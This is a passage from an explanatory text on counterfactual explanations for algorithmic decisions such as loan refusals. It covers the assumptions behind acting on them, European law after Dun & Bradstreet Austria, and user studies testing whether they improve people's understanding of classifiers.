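Companies may hesitate to offer so much freedom. Barocas and colleagues warn that diverse counterfactuals and interactive tools can reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. The first bank's boundary is a straight line, so anyone who has two exact points on it can predict every decision. Fully explaining such a simple model to an applicant therefore discloses it, which is a problem for a company that wants to keep its formula secret. A complicated classifier with many attributes would take far more queries to reconstruct.

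### Assumptions behind the advice

A counterfactual can be bad advice even when it is reported well. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that people make when they use an explanation to decide what to do.

**A change in an attribute corresponds to an action.** One action can change several attributes at once, as in the new job example. Actions also take time. If staying in the job for six more months would be enough, it makes little sense to spend those months working gruellingly hard for a raise that would have the same effect. Neither option helps an applicant who needs the money now.

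Scaling by the median absolute deviation (MAD) assumes that changes to different attributes can be compared by how much each attribute varies in the data, so two lenders with different data can give the same person different explanations. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure changes by the money, effort or time they require, but this varies from person to person.

A change that would help a loan applicant get credit can also affect the rest of her life. If she wants a new job because it offers better health insurance, she shouldn't stay in her old one just to improve her credit application. A higher income is useful for many things besides the loan, so it may be the better choice even if another change would be easier. The bank doesn't know about these goals. It could ask about her health, family and plans, but then she would have to give up privacy to get an explanation that was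 supposed to give her more control over her life. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. They suggest considering a legal duty for companies to explain decisions in the person's best interests, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

Three assumptions about the model affect what the bank should report: the model is stable, it is consistent in direction, and its output is limited to yes or no.

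According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. A bank that retrained its model would then still have to approve anyone who met the old target. Such a promise would be easier to keep if it had an expiry date.

Increasing an attribute may also help only up to a point. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. "With three years of employment, you would have got the loan" would then mislead an applicant who waits until she has six, whereas a range of two to four years would warn her. In practice, the forest that VanNostrand and colleagues trained would have approved some applicants if they had earned less and borrowed more. The researchers told participants to ignore their expectations, but 69 of the 252 still said they were confused about why the algorithm required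 particular values. One wrote that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". A range shows which values the model would accept, but doesn't justify using such a model.

Finally, the interest rate on a loan may depend on the applicant's score. Suppose the bank lends at 12% to anyone who scores above 0 and at 6% to anyone who scores above 1. With two years of employment, the applicant needs just over £42,000 for the 12% loan and just over £52,000 for the 6% loan. If she hears only about the first, she may think 12% is the only rate on offer. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable rate. The bank could prevent the misunderstanding by stating the rate in the explanation or by giving her one counterfactual for each rate.

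### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the woman who was refused a phone contract, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the credit agency to disclose much more than a counterfactual. This included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also asked for the scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the information.

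The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the company must concisely explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data and let her see which of her personal data it used. Neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

The passage about counterfactuals says only that the Austrian court "could, inter alia," find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent different data would have led to a different result. It doesn't mention points, ranges or closest counterfactuals.

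Still, the wording has some bearing on the format. A notice that lists only "income" doesn't show the applicant how much her income would have had to differ. A sentence with only the changed attributes does, but it may not show her which of her data the bank used, since it leaves out her employment. To be safe, a bank could add a list of all the attributes it considered. This is my reading, and a national court might accept less or require more.

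The judgment also addresses companies' fear of revealing their models. A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

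## Testing whether people understand the model better

A bank can send every refused applicant an accurate, readable counterfactual without ever finding out whether it helps anyone understand the classifier. Most researchers who invent search methods haven't found out either. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found that only 36 of them, or 31%, reported any test on people. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, seven compared it with another method in a user study. The proportion of papers with user tests was falling as the field grew. (Delaney and colleagues give the total as 127, which must be a misprint, since 36 is 31% of 117.)

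Keane and colleagues' survey is now old. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos put the number of algorithms at more than 350 in 2025, but still relied on the survey for the share tested on users. Keane and colleagues also found fault with many of the tests, which had too few participants, unsuitable statistics or designs that nobody could reproduce.

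### What a sound test needs

Suppose the bank recruits 200 people and shows each one 20 past applications with its decisions. Half of the people also see a counterfactual for every refusal. The bank then asks everyone to predict its decisions on 20 new applications, without explanations, and to say how well they think they understand the classifier.

The 100 people who see no counterfactuals form the control group. The bank needs them because people also learn from the decisions alone, and many will notice that applicants with high incomes get loans. If the people with counterfactuals predict 80% of the new decisions correctly and the control group predicts 78%, the counterfactuals helped very little.

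The new applications show whether people learned something they can use on another case. If the explanation stays on the screen, people may only be looking up the answer, as participants in VanNostrand and colleagues' study could when the explanation gave ranges.

The bank also has to keep people's predictions separate from their ratings of the explanation. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) point out in *Features of Explainability* that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated mechanisms. Their ratings are still worth comparing with their predictions, because an explanation that makes people feel well informed without improving their predictions could lead them to trust a bad classifier.

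Some of the new cases should be ones the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is right about 90% of the test X-rays, a doctor who diagnoses every X-ray correctly and ignores the explanations will match its decisions 90% of the time, and she will seem to understand it very well. If the experimenter chooses the X-rays so that the classifier is wrong about half of them, her score falls to 50%. Misclassified cases also show whether an explanation persuades people to accept bad advice.

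Finally, the test needs enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, an experimenter needs about 64 people in each. With 20 in each, the experimenter has the same chance only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the explanations didn't help.

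### Learning what aliens eat

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) turns this kind of test into a game. Players keep a pack of aliens without knowing what the aliens eat. At each feeding, they serve up to six leaves of each of five plants. The pack then grows or shrinks at a rate predicted by a decision tree, which Kuhl and colleagues trained on invented data. After every second feeding, all players see their last two meals and the results. Players in the counterfactual group also see a counterfactual for each meal. Because the tree predicts a growth rate and not a class, this is a similar meal that would have had a better result. After 12 feedings, the players say which plants mattered and rate the feedback.

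A program computed the counterfactuals during the game. Many other experimenters write theirs by hand, which gives them more control but leaves out the unhelpful explanations that a real search sometimes returns.

Kuhl and colleagues ran two experiments with 45 recruits each. In the harder one, more leaves of plant 2 (up to five) made the pack grow faster, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. In the easier one, plant 5 didn't matter. The table shows the answers after the game. Someone who guessed would classify 2.5 of the five plants correctly on average.

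| | Harder, no explanation | Harder, counterfactuals | Easier, no explanation | Easier, counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Correct answers about which plants mattered | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Correct answers about which plants didn't | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Average rating of the feedback's helpfulness | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

In the harder game, everyone in the control group started with 20 aliens and ended with two, the smallest pack the program allowed. Players given counterfactuals had significantly larger packs from the ninth feeding on. In the easier game, some people in the control group increased their packs without any explanation, but the counterfactual group still had larger packs from the fifth feeding on.

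Pack size is an imperfect measure of understanding, however. A counterfactual in this game is a better meal, so a player can memorise it, serve it at the next feeding and do well without knowing why it worked. The answers about the plants are better evidence. Counterfactuals clearly improved these answers in the harder game. In the easier game, the overall count showed no clear improvement, but it may hide a real difference, because everyone with counterfactuals recognised that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57% of the control group.

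### Closest or realistic meals

In another experiment with the same game, Kuhl and colleagues compared two kinds of counterfactual. One group saw the closest meal that would have worked better. The other saw only meals from the tree's training data, a simple way to ensure data plausibility. They recruited 100 people and kept 74 after checking for inattentive players, 40 in the first group and 34 in the second.

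Players who saw the closest meals built larger packs than those who saw the realistic ones, with significant differences in the last two feedings, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the opposite. The overall effect was small, and they say that it needs confirmation in a larger study. The two groups rated the explanations almost identically, averaging 3.70 and 3.64 for helpfulness, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in performance.

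The players with the closest counterfactuals were no better than the others at identifying which plants mattered. They gave 2.9 correct answers out of five, not significantly better than guessing. The other group gave 3.2, better than guessing but not significantly better than the first group. An interpretable explanation should let people both identify what a result depended on and predict new results. In this experiment, the closest counterfactuals improved at most people's ability to predict new results.

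How far the result applies outside the game depends on what "realistic" meant in it. Kuhl and colleagues sampled 10,922 training rows from a list of all possible meals, so a meal missing from the sample was no stranger than one in it. In housing data, a house with six bedrooms and the floor area of a studio is missing because it is implausible, and a buyer would recognize that. Players had no way to tell whether a meal for aliens was odd. Restricting the counterfactuals to "realistic" meals made them differ more from the player's own meal, which may have made them harder to take in, but it did not make them more believable.

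So the experiment is good evidence against moving a counterfactual further from the original than necessary. It is much weaker evidence against making counterfactuals realistic, which might help a loan applicant who already has expectations about incomes and careers. The game is also simpler than real life, because a player can change any plant at will and changing one has no effect on the others. Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusions to novices who are trying to discover how something works.

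### Judging drivers and insulin doses

Unlike alien diets, alcohol is a subject most people know something about. Warren and colleagues asked 127 volunteers to try out SafeLimit, an app that calculates whether someone is over the legal limit to drive. It uses a standard formula with five attributes: units of alcohol, body weight, how long the person has been drinking, gender, and whether their stomach is full or empty.

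In the training phase, participants judged whether each of a series of people was over the limit, then saw the app's answer. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of five. Another read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank five units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. In the test phase, everyone judged new people without seeing answers or explanations.

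People who had seen counterfactuals predicted the app's decisions better than the control group, so they had learned something they could apply to new cases. But they did no better than people who had seen causal explanations, even though the counterfactual group found their explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. Both explanations pointed to the same attribute. The counterfactual added a value on the other side of the boundary, which shows that John's limit lies between three and five units. To use this for somebody else, a participant would also have to work out how weight, time and the other attributes shift the limit.

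A larger sample may have revealed a difference. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports that Warren and colleagues later ran two experiments with more than 330 people in total, in which counterfactuals improved predictions more than causal explanations did. The advantage is probably small if 127 people weren't enough to show it.

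Warren and colleagues also found that people understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more readily than explanations about continuous attributes, such as weight. This is probably because a stomach has only two states in this app, so a single counterfactual shows both. A counterfactual that changes someone's weight from 75 to 80 kg doesn't tell the reader what would happen at 77 kg. Most search programs don't account for this difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to understand that their credit score has to go from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6, but the applicant would then need to know which scores count as "good".

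The app's answer always counted as correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would notice a mistake. Van der Waa and colleagues included mistakes in a 2021 study of a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, some participants saw a rule that distinguished the advice from an alternative, others saw a contrasting example, and a control group saw no explanation.

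The rules helped people identify the factor that decided the advice and made them feel they understood the app better. But neither the rules nor the examples helped them predict the right dose, and participants tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong. A patient can therefore name the deciding factor and still take too much insulin. The alien game had almost the opposite result. Players given the closest counterfactuals chose better meals but were no better at naming the plants that mattered. Testing one of these abilities therefore doesn't show whether people have the other.

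Whether counterfactuals make people more likely to follow wrong advice may depend on what they are compared with. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a study by Lee and Chew in which clinicians and laypeople assessed a physical condition with an AI system's help. They relied less on its wrong assessments when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw which features had mattered. Counterfactuals were therefore the safer of the two explanations, but this doesn't show that they are safer than no explanation.

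### Finding another way to succeed

A loan applicant who can't follow the bank's suggestion has to find another change that would work, which requires predicting the classifier's decision on applications she hasn't seen. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this ability with a task about internships.

Participants played career counsellors for students whose applications had failed. Each student's CV had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. They had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent. They earned a bonus for successful plans, and a larger one for quicker plans.

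In the first experiment, participants saw either the nearest CV that the classifier would have accepted or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The list resembles the reasons that American lenders give for refusing credit. Sometimes the timetable allowed a student to complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. At other times those courses took three, although another combination that the classifier would have accepted took only two. The classifier had no data on the timetable, just as a bank has none on an applicant's childcare or health.

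One further experiment compared the ranked list with a bar chart of each skill's importance, and another compared it with a pair of counterfactuals. Each analysis included about 100 people, all of whom saw both explanations. The semesters in the table are averages for successful plans.

| Experiment | Explanation | Successful plans | Semesters, convenient timetable | Semesters, inconvenient timetable |
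|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

When the timetable was inconvenient, only about one in ten successful plans took the quick route among people shown one counterfactual, compared with about half among people shown the ranked list. Most people shown a counterfactual copied it closely, even though they knew that the student might lose her home. People shown the list more often mentioned time when they explained their choices, and moved on to the next skill when a course came too late.

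The classifier added up the stars with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so one star in the most important skill was worth as much as one star in each of the next two combined. Participants never saw these weights, but the list at least suggested that they could replace one skill with others. A counterfactual shows a single combination that works, with few hints about what could replace any part of it.

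Showing people two counterfactuals raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points over the list. When one counterfactual fitted the timetable and the other didn't, people also needed fewer semesters than with the list (2.13 instead of 2.34). But when neither fitted, almost everyone still followed one of them. The second counterfactual gave people another option but apparently did little to help them work out a third.

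About three quarters of the participants said they preferred counterfactuals to the list, whether they had seen one or two at a time. They liked having exact numbers, which made the task easier. But their preference would have been a poor guide to which explanation helped the students most.

Upadhyay and colleagues built the inconvenient timetable so that the counterfactual would lead to a slow plan. Their results show that this can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. A ranked list also described this classifier unusually well, because a weighted sum gives the skills the same order of importance for every student. If a classifier counted statistics only for students who could also program, a single list couldn't describe it for everyone.

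### Why the results conflict

Counterfactuals helped people feed aliens and judge drivers, but didn't help them predict insulin doses. When students needed another route, a plain list worked better than counterfactuals. One possible reason for these mixed results is that people know more about some subjects than others.

The evidence for this is mixed. Upadhyay and colleagues report that Wang and Yin compared counterfactuals with feature-importance explanations in 2021. When the model predicted whether criminals would reoffend, a fairly familiar subject, the feature-importance explanations improved people's understanding of the model and their awareness of its uncertainty, and affected their trust. When it predicted the type of forest in an area, which few people know about, Wang and Yin found no such effects. This suggests that people need some background knowledge to use an explanation.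 But counterfactuals helped most in the alien game, where nobody had any background knowledge.

Too much knowledge can also keep people from using an explanation. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, judges interviewed by Yacoby and colleagues first misread counterfactual explanations of a defendant's risk score, then eventually ignored them and relied on their own expertise.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, by Celar and Byrne, describes four experiments in which participants studied an AI system's decisions in familiar or unfamiliar domains, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then predicted decisions on new cases. Upadhyay and colleagues looked at people's own decisions instead of their predictions of the system's, and report that counterfactuals improved those decisions more than causal explanations did.

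Differences in how the studies measured understanding explain more of the conflict between their results than familiarity does. Van der Waa and colleagues found a benefit when people had to name the deciding factor, but none when they had to predict a dose. Warren and colleagues asked only whether a driver was over or under the limit, which is easier than choosing an amount. In a study by Lage and colleagues that Warren and colleagues review, people were slower and less accurate when asked whether a change to the input would alter a recommendation than when asked to predict the recommendation itself. An explanation could therefore look helpful or useless depending on which of these questions the experimenter asked.

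The result also depends on what the control group sees. People given counterfactuals did better than people given no explanation in the alien game and the drink-driving study, but did not make better predictions in the insulin study. When the control group saw another explanation that pointed to the relevant attributes, counterfactuals had little or no advantage in Warren and colleagues' experiments and did worse in part of Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments. So counterfactuals can help people without helping them more than a simple list of attributes would.

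Kuhl and colleagues suspect that practice explains the different results. Their players tried something, got feedback and tried again, while participants in many other studies read a series of explanations and only then took a test. They contrast their result with a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, where people had to learn how attributes called A, B and C affected an outcome. Kuhl and colleagues say that "what if" explanations in that study helped no more than having no explanation. But Keane and colleagues say the same study showed that all its explanations helped, so it can't settle whether practice matters. An experiment could easily test this by letting one group feed the aliens after each explanation while another group only watches. Until experiments vary one such factor at a time, any explanation of the conflicting results will be partly guesswork.

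### Whether computed scores can replace people

User studies are slow and expensive, so most researchers judge their methods by scores a program can compute, such as how few attributes changed or how close the result is to real data. These scores would be a reasonable substitute if they predicted how well people understand the explanations, or at least what people think of them.

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether these predict people's opinions. They selected 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and had 167 people rate 12 each. Participants judged whether the model's decision was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one overall score.

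They then computed seven measures for each counterfactual. These covered the number of changed attributes, the distance from the original, the distance from real cases, how unrelated the changed attributes were to one another, whether a second classifier agreed with the new class, and how many of the classifier's most important attributes had changed. The remaining measure, the trust score, is

distance to the nearest cases of any other class / distance to the nearest cases of the new class

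A counterfactual that is 2 units from approved applicants and 3 units from refused ones has a trust score of 1.5. A higher score means the counterfactual is closer to cases of its new class, relative to its distance from the other class.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating (*r* = 0.307), accounting for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

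The results also differed between data sets. For mushrooms, the number of changes and the distances correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, most correlations were positive, and the trust score and two other measures had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52 with several ratings. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes in the mushroom explanations and more comprehensive ones in the obesity explanations.

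However, the direction of these preferences is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If Liedeker and colleagues didn't reverse the scale, a positive correlation means that people liked an explanation less as the score rose. The signs would still differ between data sets, but the preferences would be the opposite of those in the paper.

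Combining the measures didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of statistical model, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the example they examine most closely, the best combination explained 33% of the variation. Since that was the best of 127 attempts on only 25 counterfactuals, it would probably do worse on new ones.

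The study was too small to rule out a useful connection. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per data set, it had an 80% chance of detecting only correlations of at least 0.5, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. All the counterfactuals were valid and came from the same search method, so the study can't show how people would react to a wider range of explanations. The overall rating also includes the question about the model's accuracy, which people can answer without reading the explanation.

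Most importantly, the study measured ratings rather than understanding. Players in the alien game rated both kinds of counterfactual the same but fed their aliens better with one of them. Most of the career counsellors preferred the explanation that led to slower plans. A score that predicted ratings perfectly would not have shown the difference between the groups in the game, and using it to choose an explanation for a student with an inconvenient timetable would have led to the worse one.

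There is little evidence from users for the common assumption that counterfactuals with fewer changes are better. Keane and colleagues describe studies by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one. A single change is easier to read, but people may find it too simple to believe.

Scores can predict people's choices better if they account for the person. Choudhury and colleagues studied which changes people would prefer to make to get a loan. In a pilot study, 20 people each chose between two counterfactuals in 20 scenarios. They picked the one closer to the original application about 64% of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs that ordinary distance and a weighted distance ranked differently, so this figure doesn't show how well distance predicts choices in general. Participants' comments showed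 that they disagreed about which changes were hard. One ranked changing their education as the most difficult, and another ranked improving their credit score as the most difficult.

In the main study, 41 people completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between two counterfactuals in 25 scenarios. A statistical model used these choices to estimate how difficult each person found it to change income, credit score, employment, education and the size of the loan. The program could then compute a personal distance:

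sum over all attributes of (personal weight × change / range of the attribute)

In the second interview, participants chose a counterfactual with a small personal distance over one with a small ordinary distance 80% of the time. They also rejected changes beyond certain limits. One person said that an income rise of more than 20% would require a new job. Someone with that limit would reject the advice to our loan applicant, who would have to earn about 40% more. Rounding the numbers did not affect participants' choices.

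Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and the personal distances into a model that predicts which counterfactual a person will choose. They report 84% accuracy, but that is only 27 correct predictions out of 32, and those cases came from the same interviews that inspired the model. Even if the 32 choices were independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 93%.

These weights could help a bank suggest changes an applicant would be willing to make. They don't measure how well people understand the classifier, because participants never had to predict its decisions. Someone can sensibly choose to borrow less instead of earning more without knowing how the bank would treat an applicant with a different job.
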